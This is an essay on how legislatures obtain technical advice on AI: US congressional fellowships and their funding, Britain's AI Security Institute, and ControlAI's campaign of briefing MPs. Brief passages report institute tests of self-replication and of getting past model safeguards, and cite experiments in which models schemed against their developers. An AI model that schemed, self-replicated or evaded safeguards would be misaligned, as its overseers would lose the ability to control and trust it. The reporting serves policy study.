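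Even a good report is useful only if someone in the legislator's office reads it. R Street's *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018) noted that by 2018 House committees had half as many employees as in 1985, and the GAO had lost 41% of its staff.

### Lending experts to Congress

Scientific societies have lent researchers to Congress since the 1970s, about three dozen a year by the early 2000s. Travis Moore, a former congressional staffer, founded TechCongress to do the same for computing, and its first fellows started in January 2016. It recruits software engineers, security researchers and others with technical experience, teaches them how Congress works and pays them a stipend. The fellows then interview with legislators' offices, and either side can decline, so fellows can avoid offices whose politics they dislike. TechCongress has placed more than a hundred people.

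The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit founded in 2022, focuses on AI and biotechnology. According to a Rutgers jobs notice, it pays its fellows to work full-time for one to two years. Applicants choose Congress, the executive branch or a think tank, and all receive the same training and help finding a host. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes a new senior level for people with around 12 or more years of experience, who may lead projects and advise senior officials. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks. By 2025 Horizon counted more than 85 current and former fellows.

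Fellows in congressional offices do much the same work as other staff, including writing briefings, drafting questions for hearings and checking whether a bill's definitions make technical sense. They can also tell a legislator which of a company's claims to doubt. Outside groups that brief offices about AI risk, covered in a later section, may meet a fellow first.

There is little evidence of the programmes' effect. Grantable, a funding directory, reports that more than 90% of Horizon's alumni move into full-time jobs in policy and government. Some fellows stay and become influential. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy researcher, joined Senator Ron Wyden's office through TechCongress in 2017 and remained as an adviser. But people who apply for such a programme already want to work in policy, and many would have found jobs there anyway. A fairer measure would compare fellows with similar applicants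 who narrowly missed a place. That comparison would show only the effect on careers. The effect on laws is harder to isolate because a fellow's best work appears under a legislator's name.

In 2026 Horizon added an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which aims to place experienced people, especially those who have already worked in government, as soon as possible. Horizon's usual timetable is slower, with applications closing on 30 August 2026 for jobs that start in 2027. Its *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government* explains that new presidential orders had given several agencies urgent work on AI and computer security, and that some of them lacked the staff to do it. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had lost about a third of its workforce in a year.

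The government also recruits directly through Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management launched in December 2025 to bring technologists into federal agencies. It aimed to hire about 1,000 people in its first group, for up to two years, at salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. In 2026 the president told the office to use Tech Force to hire more cybersecurity specialists, and to set up a reserve of vetted AI experts whom agencies could call on. All these people work for the executive branch, so if Tech Force succeeds and Congress does nothing similar, legislators will be at an even greater disadvantage in technical expertise than Mosher thought they were in 1972.

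### The argument over who pays

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding fellows, through Horizon, who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Reducing existential risk from AI was one of the foundation's priorities, and its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics told Bordelon that this network was directing Congress towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination. Some also thought that licensing advanced AI, an idea then popular among people worried about extinction, would protect the leading companies from competitors. Open Philanthropy had personal and financial links to two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

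Horizon replied that it promoted no policy agenda and that fellows answered to their host offices. It also recruits people with conservative views. Many who attend its workshops go on to other programmes, including a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026). A second article by Bordelon, in December 2023, reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for a different group of AI fellows, placed in Senate offices by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Offices that refused help paid for by people worried about extinction might therefore end up with help paid for by the companies they were trying to regulate.

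A funder has influence before a fellow starts work, by deciding which kind of expert an overstretched office can have for free. A foundation mainly concerned about jobs would have paid for labour economists. Horizon's reply addresses only whether funders give fellows orders, which was never the most likely problem. The critics showed where the money came from, but not that it changed policy, which would take a bill or a vote that would have gone differently without the fellows. Legislators can ignore a fellow's memo, and the Congress sitting at the time passed no licensing law. Disclosure helps a little, since a senator who knows who pays a fellow can take that into account. If Congress wants advisers who owe nothing to a foundation or a company, it has to pay for them, and OTA's last full budget was only about $33 million in 2019 prices.

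### What each arrangement does badly

OTA was publicly funded and had no donors to please, but it was not fully independent, because the legislators whose plans it examined also controlled its budget. It learned to avoid recommendations partly to survive. Because a fellow's advice is not published, the fellow can be franker, but nobody outside the office can check the advice, whereas anyone could read Carter's paper and list its mistakes.

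The permanent office has a clearer advantage in institutional memory. OTA's analysts often spent years on a subject and could still answer questions long after a report came out. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, legislators went looking for OTA's 1993 reports on weapons of mass destruction. A fellow may spend the first months learning how a bill moves through Congress and leave soon after becoming useful, unless the congressional office finds money to keep them. The New Atlantis noted that earlier science fellows also rarely had time to study a technical matter in depth.

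Fellows are far quicker once they are in place, and can answer a question before a vote that afternoon. Speed matters more for AI than it did for lie detectors, because a two-year study of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) would come out after developers had replaced the model several times. OTA also had faster products, such as briefings and background papers, but Carter's paper showed the risk of using one on a contentious subject without a panel to share the blame.

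Neither arrangement lets Congress find out for itself what an AI model can do. The 1972 law bars OTA from running laboratories or test facilities, so even a revived office would have to rely on the companies' own results or on the Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI. Britain, by contrast, hired researchers in 2023 to test the models inside government.

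## Britain's AI Security Institute, 2023–2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, often before companies release them. It grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023, and it was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its researchers work for ministers, not for Parliament. The institute cannot make a company hand over a model, and it cannot stop a release.

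### A decade of groundwork

*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, traces concern in Britain about catastrophic AI risks to the progress of companies such as London's DeepMind around 2012. Discussion of regulation at the time was mostly about bias and discrimination.

The first organised attempts to interest the government came from Oxford. Around 2014 a group there that included Toby Ord and Haydn Belfield held more than a dozen meetings with politicians, advisers and civil servants. They worked through the Global Priorities Project, a small policy unit linked to a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism. They brought hundreds of ideas, on poverty and animal welfare as well as extinction, and policymakers turned nearly all of them down. Most would have cost money or political goodwill, and shelters against global disasters seemed too weird to them.

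Two ideas got further. One was an international panel on the risks of biotechnology, modelled on the UN's climate panel. Stephen Stedman, a former UN assistant secretary-general, had already asked more than fifty experts about such a panel. He found no senior figure willing to champion it and returned the rest of the funding. The other idea was an inquiry by a parliamentary science committee, which would have obliged the government to reply in writing. But a committee mostly compiles its witnesses' views, and in 2014 the witnesses would have disagreed about what governments should do. The group concluded that both ideas were premature.

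The group got several departments to read a report on new technological risks, and two of its members wrote about existential risk for the government chief scientist's annual report. Meetings had been easier to get than anyone expected, but the group lacked a proposal that a minister could easily adopt.

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk took a more patient approach. A guide by Rios Rojas and colleagues describes, step by step, six examples of the centre's work with governments. In one, researchers answered a House of Lords call for evidence on AI, drafting in a shared document and keeping the final paper short. In another, they advised the Cabinet Office, where the guide recommends following a script. Two more concerned Parliament: a campaign for a bill to protect future generations, and a cross-party group of legislators on the same subject. For the parliamentary work,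 the centre kept a database of politicians and their interests, and approached them with a brief paper. The remaining two were advice to international organisations on forecasting methods and a workshop for diplomats working on the Biological Weapons Convention.

The guide presents all six as successes, so it doesn't show how often such efforts fail. The Oxford group's record of rejections is more useful for that. None of this work produced a testing laboratory or a rule, but by 2023 Britain had researchers who knew the subject and officials who were aware of it.

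### Why 2023 moved so fast

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and for the first time ministers could try a capable AI model themselves. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. In April Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, argued in the *Financial Times* for slowing what he called a race to "God-like AI". Later that month the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models. The taskforce was meant to build up British industry as much as to make the models safe.

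On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and the official account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. The extinction statement was published six days later. In June Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety and made Hogarth chair of the taskforce, reporting directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The taskforce already had its funding before the extinction statement, so the statement cannot have created it, but it probably helped turn the taskforce towards safety.

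Matt Clifford, an investor who represented Sunak in preparing the summit, explained the hurry to MPs on 8 November (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He said Sunak had believed that summer that the world was in "the calm before the storm". GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and Clifford expected the models of 2024 to cost between 10 and 100 times as much, or $600 million to $6 billion. More investment reliably produced more capable models, but nobody, including the developers, could predict what a particular model would be able to do.

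Clifford also gave two reasons why the companies could not do all the testing themselves. The first was that they did not know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats, because much of that knowledge is secret and held by governments. The second was competition. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival, but with competitors close behind, a company would lose customers with each further month of testing.

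The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Clifford told the MPs that in the summer the organisers would probably have settled for getting AI safety onto the international agenda, but twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. They also agreed to commission a scientific review under Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report, and two more summits were planned. Nine AI companies and a group of friendly governments agreed that governments would test the next generation of models before release. China was not part of that agreement. Clifford said this had been the plan from the start, since Chinese and Western companies served separate markets and the testing required close cooperation on security.

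Clifford had an obvious interest in calling the summit a success, but his account of the timing is persuasive. In Kingdon's terms, a startling product had created the problem, and a prime minister was looking for an international role. The proposal was also unusually easy to adopt, because Sunak could set up a testing team with money already promised and no new law, and the companies were willing to cooperate. The Oxford group could not offer a proposal this easy to adopt in 2014.

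### Hiring people who could earn more elsewhere

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the technology department employed one full-time researcher in frontier AI. To test the models, the government had to hire people whom AI companies also wanted.

The institute paid researchers more than the civil service normally would by adding a technical allowance to the standard salary, and it advertised pay of between about £65,000 and £145,000. Senior people at the leading companies earn several times the upper figure, so the institute also offered things the companies could not, such as access to classified knowledge and to ministers. Secondments let academics join without giving up their university posts, and Yarin Gal, a computer scientist at Oxford, became the taskforce's first research director. The institute described itself as a start-up inside government, with freedom to choose its research and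 publish much of it. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind to be chief scientist, and Jade Leung came from OpenAI to be chief technology officer. Leung also became AI adviser to the prime minister, Keir Starmer, in 2025.

By 2025 the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. It also lists more than £15 million in research grants to outsiders. In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

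Hiring from AI companies puts the institute's independence at risk, because staff may have friends, shares or future jobs there. Hogarth had invested in Anthropic and agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built models like Anthropic's. The October 2026 package raises the same question about the government's independence, because it includes a new biosecurity laboratory to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for their models.

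### From a model to a minister's desk

The companies give the institute access by agreement, and the terms vary. Clifford told MPs that testers should at least be able to use a model in every way the public will. If a company plans to offer only a chatbot, testers can test the chatbot. If customers will be able to retrain the model on their own data, testers need to try that too, since retraining can remove safeguards. A model that anyone will be able to download needs full testing. The institute also obtained what Clifford called "logging-free access", under which companies do not use the testers' questions in later versions of the model, because a question about a weapon might itself reveal a secret.

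An evaluation starts with something a government would want to know, such as whether a model could help a novice grow a virus or break into a company's network. For biology, the testers may compare a model's answers with those of scientists, or compare people who use the model with people who have only the internet. For hacking, they can have the model attack a simulated network and count how many steps of the attack it completes. A separate team tries to get past the safeguards that should make a model refuse to help.

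A minister gets a success rate, a comparison with human experts and a trend over time, and a judgement of what these mean for national security. The company usually sees the results too and can fix a weakness before release. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because better instructions or tools might have raised it. Good results do not certify that the model is safe.

The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models over two years.

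| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks suited to an apprentice | about 10% completed, early 2024 | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour | under 5% completed, late 2023 | over 40% |
| Simplified tests of skills needed for self-replication | 5% success, 2023 | 60% |
| Time experts needed to find a general way past one model's safeguards | 10 minutes | over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

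The institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks a model could finish alone, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, models would progress from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks in two years. In biology, the best models' advice on failed laboratory experiments was up to 90% better than advice from experts with doctorates.

Breaking the safeguards took about 40 times longer on the later of the two models, but the institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. The results most relevant to loss of control concern self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers, which would make it hard to switch off. The models succeeded at simplified versions of the steps involved, but the institute thought a real attempt was unlikely to work. It saw no model try to replicate spontaneously,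 which was reassuring about the models of 2025, but the success rate on the simplified steps had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

Later models did better still. In December, Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that two OpenAI systems had beaten the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours. Ministers can no longer use an evaluation to judge which model is more dangerous once every new model passes it, so the institute has to keep building harder tests.

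### When the companies say no

The voluntary system was slow to start. In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading company that had given the institute any early access. Later that year the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

A more serious failure came in September 2026. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) said this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its testing before a release. Two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) said the institute would not have access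 to new models from either company.

The pressure came at least partly from Washington. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the institute but dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph story that Reuters summarised in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then said testing before release would continue.

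Since 2023 critics had worried that a company might refuse access to its models for commercial reasons, but few had considered that it might do so at the request of an allied government. Nearly all the companies that build the most capable models are American, so Britain needs the goodwill of the White House as well as the developers to test them.

### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told a committee chair in a letter that "security" better described its work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reported that the institute had gained a team on criminal misuse. The government said that the institute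 would not work on bias or freedom of speech, although Clifford had told MPs in November 2023 that he counted bias as a safety risk.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's written statement, *AI Security Institute*, presented the change as part of a contest between states and referred to democracies keeping their lead in AI. AI Now, an American research institute critical of the industry, objected to a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It thought the government was turning towards military uses of frontier AI even though such systems have security weaknesses of their own.

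The timing suggests diplomacy played a part. Three days earlier, at the Paris AI summit, US Vice-President J.D. Vance had attacked excessive concern with safety, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the final declaration. The institute's American counterpart dropped "safety" from its own name that June, becoming CAISI.

Work on existential risk survived the change. In October 2025 a minister still listed "risks from autonomous systems" among the institute's subjects (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*), and the Trends Report's tests of self-replication came out two months later. Most of what the institute dropped was research on social harms. Its new name left out "safety", a word favoured by people worried about extinction, but it lost few of the staff who worked on that problem.

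### The law that did not come

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. That November Kyle said a bill would follow within a year. The bill would turn the companies' testing promises into legal duties and make the institute independent of ministers.

Ministers then gradually stopped talking about a new law. In March 2025 an MP asked about giving the institute regulatory powers, and the junior minister Feryal Clark replied that the government was "clear in its ambition to bring forward legislation" on the most powerful systems (Clark 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). In July she answered a similar question without mentioning a new law, saying that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use" (Clark 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Lloyd gave the same answer in October.

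Under regulation at the point of use, the medicines regulator, for instance, checks an AI tool that hospitals use to read scans. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* praises this approach as adaptable, but notes that many of the regulators lack money, powers and technical expertise. The approach also leaves no sector's regulator responsible for the stage that matters most for existential risk, when a company may use a powerful model internally for months before any hospital or bank buys it.

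In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) reports that by the autumn of 2026 ministers disagreed about how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. When a Commons committee asked about the government's plans in September, Narayan (2026) replied that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Parliament had meanwhile begun to consider a superintelligence bill and a new government clause on AI companies, which the next section covers.

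### Regulator or adviser?

ControlAI, a London campaign group, argued that the institute should become the regulator. The case is mostly practical, since the institute already has the staff, the tests and the relationships with companies, and a new body would have to compete for the same few experts. Regulatory power would also give the institute's findings some force. At present, a company can release a model even if the institute decides it is dangerous.

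The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, replied that regulatory powers would damage the AI Security Institute's research role. Companies now show the AI Security Institute unfinished models and discuss weaknesses with its staff. They would probably be more guarded with a body that could fine them, and lawyers would attend the meetings. Researchers who joined to study new dangers might leave if the job turned into checking paperwork. A regulator that had approved a model based on its own test would also have a conflict of interest, because it would have a reason not to look for faults in that test. Chargaff raised a similar objection to the NIH's double role in gene splicing.

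These are good reasons to keep the two jobs apart, but they don't justify leaving the second one undone. A separate regulator could make the enforcement decisions and ask the institute for technical advice. It would need some experts of its own to understand the advice, and in a field this small it would probably hire a few of them from the institute.

Two parliamentary committees supported an AI regulator in the autumn of 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called in September for a single regulator with enforcement powers. It mainly addressed decisions about individuals, such as those that people might need a way to appeal. The other, the Commons business committee, dealt with frontier models.

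### "Guardrails for growth"

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry on 13 October 2026 by questioning former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety. It put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind the same day, and then heard from the institute and senior officials, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The Oxford group had judged a similar inquiry premature twelve years earlier, but by 2026 the committee could call witnesses who had built or tested the models.

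The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. It agreed its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), in four weeks and published it on 18 November. The MPs called the institute's work "invaluable" but pointed out that the institute was not a regulator, and they wanted a separate one. Voluntary cooperation, they wrote, did not guarantee access to new models or the disclosure of incidents, and it did not resolve disagreements between the government and a company about safety.

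The report identifies ten gaps in British arrangements. Several follow directly from the institute's lack of power: nobody can demand access to a model, require a company to report an incident, or halt a release. Others concern how companies train models, use them internally and keep them contained before release. The committee also wanted independent checks of companies' safety claims, stronger safeguards before anyone publishes a model that cannot be recalled, and better protection for whistleblowers. The hardest gap to fill may be the first, which is that the government has never defined which harms it would accept. Without that definition, a regulator would have no standard for deciding when to stop a release.

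The committee presented its case as economic policy. Its report opens with estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the economy, and the committee argues that people will not adopt AI they do not trust. The summary does not mention extinction, although the report lists loss of control among the risks. This was a sensible way to address a government preoccupied with growth, but the case would weaken if ministers came to believe that rules would slow adoption.

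A formal government reply is not due until January 2027, but the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave an informal one to the BBC on 6 December, rejecting a legal duty to test models before release. Reynolds said no single country could pass such a law, and that Britain might find it had "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes Reynolds as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to go away. Constantin adds, citing the Guardian, that officials feared the institute could lose its early access even if the regulator were a separate body. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

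Reynolds's fear is reasonable, since Britain is a small part of the companies' market and they had shown in September how quickly they could withdraw. But Britain had no such law when they withdrew, so avoiding legislation does not secure access either. The European Union has imposed legal duties on the developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the leading American companies still sell there, although Europe is a much larger market, which weakens the comparison. Before deciding, ministers could publicly ask the companies whether they would give up British customers to avoid a test that most of them already take voluntarily.

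## Briefing legislators one by one, 2023–2026

While ministers put off the AI law that Labour had promised, advisers from ControlAI, the campaign group that wanted AISI to become a regulator, met ordinary members of Parliament one at a time. They asked each member to sign a public statement about the risk of extinction. By 5 May 2026 they had 125 signatures, with about three people doing the briefings. That autumn the government rejected a bill that ControlAI had written, then made its own proposal for some new powers over AI companies. It is unclear whether the campaign had much influence on that proposal.

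### From a cold email to a signature

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, recalls looking first for politicians who were already interested in AI, finding this slow, and switching to cold emails. More people agreed to meet than expected. If nobody answered, the advisers kept writing, because a reply seemed to depend mostly on whose message was at the top of the inbox that day. Some politicians thanked them for persisting. At the end of a meeting, the advisers asked which colleague they should see next.

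Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 parliamentarians. Roughly a third were MPs, a third were peers, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. More than four in five knew little about AI beyond using a chatbot now and then. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have none. Many parliamentarians therefore valued having 45 minutes to ask basic questions. They also arrived with assumptions that the advisers had to uncover before going further. One staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and one parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop a dangerous project because that is a board's job.

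The advisers began by handing the politician the 2023 extinction statement and letting them read the signatories' names. García Martínez reasoned that if the advisers opened by saying AI might kill everyone, the politician would reply "How so?", and an unknown campaigner lacked the standing to answer. If the politician objected that chief executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment, the advisers pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak about the risks, and that some company employees had been willing to give up shares worth millions to do the same.

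The advisers then gave an explanation simple enough for a politician to repeat. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but they "grow" an AI model from data, so they do not really know how it works. The advisers backed this up with experiments by Apollo Research, a testing group, in which models schemed against their developers. They also brought press cuttings, which politicians often asked to keep, and a poll by ControlAI and YouGov in which 79% of people supported a British AI regulator.

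Finally, the advisers asked the legislator to sign a statement of three short paragraphs. The first reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called extinction from AI a global priority. The second contrasts specialised AI, which helps science and medicine, with superintelligent systems that "would compromise national and global security". The third calls on Britain to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". When ControlAI tested the text on some MPs and staffers, those readers predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word, but the drafting made it easier to accept. Signatories acknowledge that experts gave a warning, and do not have to predict extinction themselves. And since the promise came from Labour's manifesto, a Labour MP could sign without opposing the party.

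After supporters signed, ControlAI asked them to speak publicly and then to act in Parliament, such as by holding a debate or tabling an amendment.

### Why collect names?

ControlAI's stated aim is "common knowledge", a game theory term for something that everyone knows, and that everyone knows everyone else knows. An MP who privately worries about superintelligence may keep quiet for fear that colleagues would laugh. A published list of names removes that fear by showing MPs what their colleagues think. They would not learn this from private briefings, even if every MP had one.

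Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 MPs are worried. Ten will speak up whatever happens, another 30 once they see ten others do so, and the remaining 60 once they see 40. If MPs can't see who has already spoken, the total stays at ten, but with a public list it reaches 100. If only nine are willing to go first, the total stays at nine even with the list, so a campaign could do nearly everything right and still not get any more MPs to speak up.

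If the theory is right, recruitment should speed up as the list grows. By May 2025 about a third of the politicians García Martínez had met had signed, which suggests some 25 signatures, or three to five a month. (The range is wide because ControlAI's staff have dated the first briefings to September 2024, while the main evaluation of the campaign starts in December.) ControlAI passed 100 signatures by February 2026 and reached 125 in May, gaining about eight a month in both periods. Recruitment sped up, then held steady. Practice or a year of news about more capable AI could explain the increase as well as common knowledge can.

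### Fast, but how efficient?

The pseudonymous author lgonza and a co-author wrote the fullest assessment. Both belong to the Torchbearer Community, a volunteer network that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They declare this as a potential conflict of interest. They conclude that giving ControlAI more money is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

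By the advisers' count, 93 of the 125 signatories sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. The advisers had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office. About 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. This rate is a poor guide to how the rest of Parliament would respond, because politicians who accept a meeting about AI risk are already more interested than those who ignore four emails. Since 48.5% of 160 is 78, about 40 or more of the signatories must have signed without a meeting or before it started. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but these directly produced only five to ten signatures.

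lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They stress speed and the small size of the team, but their table also allows a fairer measure, which is signatures per year of staff time. ControlAI's three advisers worked for 16 months, or four staff-years, and 125 divided by four is about 31. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, won over 246 MPs and peers in five and a half years with one or two people on parliamentary work. That is between 5.5 and 11 staff-years, and between 22 and 45 signatures for each. The table below does the same sum for the campaigns that sought legislators' support most directly.

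| Campaign | Legislators | Time | Per year | Parliamentary staff | Per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | about 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 3–5 | 2–3 |

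Only the Big Ask gained names faster than ControlAI, and it had several times the staff and asked for less, since most of its supporters only signed a parliamentary motion. But in names per staff-year, ControlAI falls in the middle of Zero Hour's range, and its figure drops to 25 if the briefings began in September 2024. All of Zero Hour's supporters sat at Westminster, and counting only ControlAI's Westminster signatories would give it 23, near the bottom of Zero Hour's range. Counting everyone who worked for each campaign would favour ControlAI, with 6 to 10 names per staff-year against Zero Hour's 3, although most of Zero Hour's 15 or so people were volunteers.

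The evaluators' best argument is that ControlAI had a harder subject. Zero Hour started after Parliament had passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency. When ControlAI started, by the evaluators' account, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. The evaluators also compared ControlAI with well-known and fairly successful campaigns, which is a demanding standard. But ControlAI could show people a warning signed by Nobel laureates and remind them of a manifesto promise, and few new campaigns begin with either. Signatures are also not the goal, and the Big Ask ended with the Climate Change Act 2008, which its supporters had wanted from the start.

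### Who sees ministers

AI companies concentrated on ministers, who had the power to decide. Using official records from October 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters. The technology department held 314 of them, about five a week. Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all non-industry groups combined had 28. ControlAI had about one recorded meeting with a minister across the whole government.

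The evaluators concede this is not a like-for-like comparison. Ministers are supposed to meet companies, and MPs do not have to disclose their meetings, so nobody can count how often the industry briefs them. Several of the MPs and staffers García Martínez met said technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits.

In Britain, the government controls most of the Commons timetable, and a bill it opposes almost never passes. ControlAI had the signatures of about 46 of the 650 MPs. Those MPs could raise the subject, but they could not pass a law without ministers' support.

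### Debates, an amendment and a bill

On 8 January 2026 peers debated how to keep advanced AI under human control, prompted by a speech in which the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, discussed AI systems that might evade human oversight. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, Lord Fairfax thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his opening speech. He asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban. Baroness Ritchie also mentioned ControlAI's briefings. Two other peers made arguments the group uses, without naming it. Baroness Foster said that AI systems are grown, not built, and Lord Goldsmith quoted the head of Anthropic guessing that people understand perhaps 3% of how they work. García Martínez had listed both points the previous year among the group's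 memorable arguments. Many people repeat them, so the peers may not have got them from ControlAI, but this is what one would expect if the briefings were working.

Other peers in the debate raised different issues. Baroness Kidron was more worried about Britain's dependence on American suppliers. Baroness Bennett doubted that language models would ever reach human-level intelligence and spoke about a power cut in Berlin. Lord Leong, replying for the government, praised AISI and repeated that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use. He personally doubted that one bill could cover everything. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* lists this debate and one other Lords debate on superintelligence among the organisation's results.

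On 18 March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel made the first attempt to change the law by proposing an amendment, NC12, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, which had 11 co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party. It would have allowed a minister to order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system in an emergency, defined as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. The minister would also have had to report on what might cause such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. The Commons had not considered NC12 by early May. By September, peers were calling for the same kind of emergency powers, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*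 (Kelly, 2026).

Sobel then sought a full ban, introducing an Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drafted the bill. It would make developing, deploying or operating superintelligence a crime punishable by large fines or prison, and would require the government to seek a worldwide ban. It defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can displace, get around or overpower the relevant human authorities. A developer may not know whether a system has this ability until after building it, so the bill also covers monitoring and restricting the steps that lead up to superintelligence.

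Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue a treaty. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, among them. Fewer MPs and peers signed this letter than had signed ControlAI's milder statement by May, but the letter committed them to much more because it backed criminal penalties.

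The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. At Labour's conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said Britain lacked the electricity and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted by Breese thought he had overstated the law. Developers can buy licences for copyrighted material, and those who copy it without permission usually risk a lawsuit from its owners rather than prosecution. The shortage of data centres was not a legal ban, and the government was trying to end it.

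### The government's own clause

Within weeks, on 12 October, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that the government was now considering how to strengthen the cyber bill against "AI cyber and loss of control risks", for instance by having organisations report near misses. He also announced work on a plan for responding when AI agents cause serious harm.

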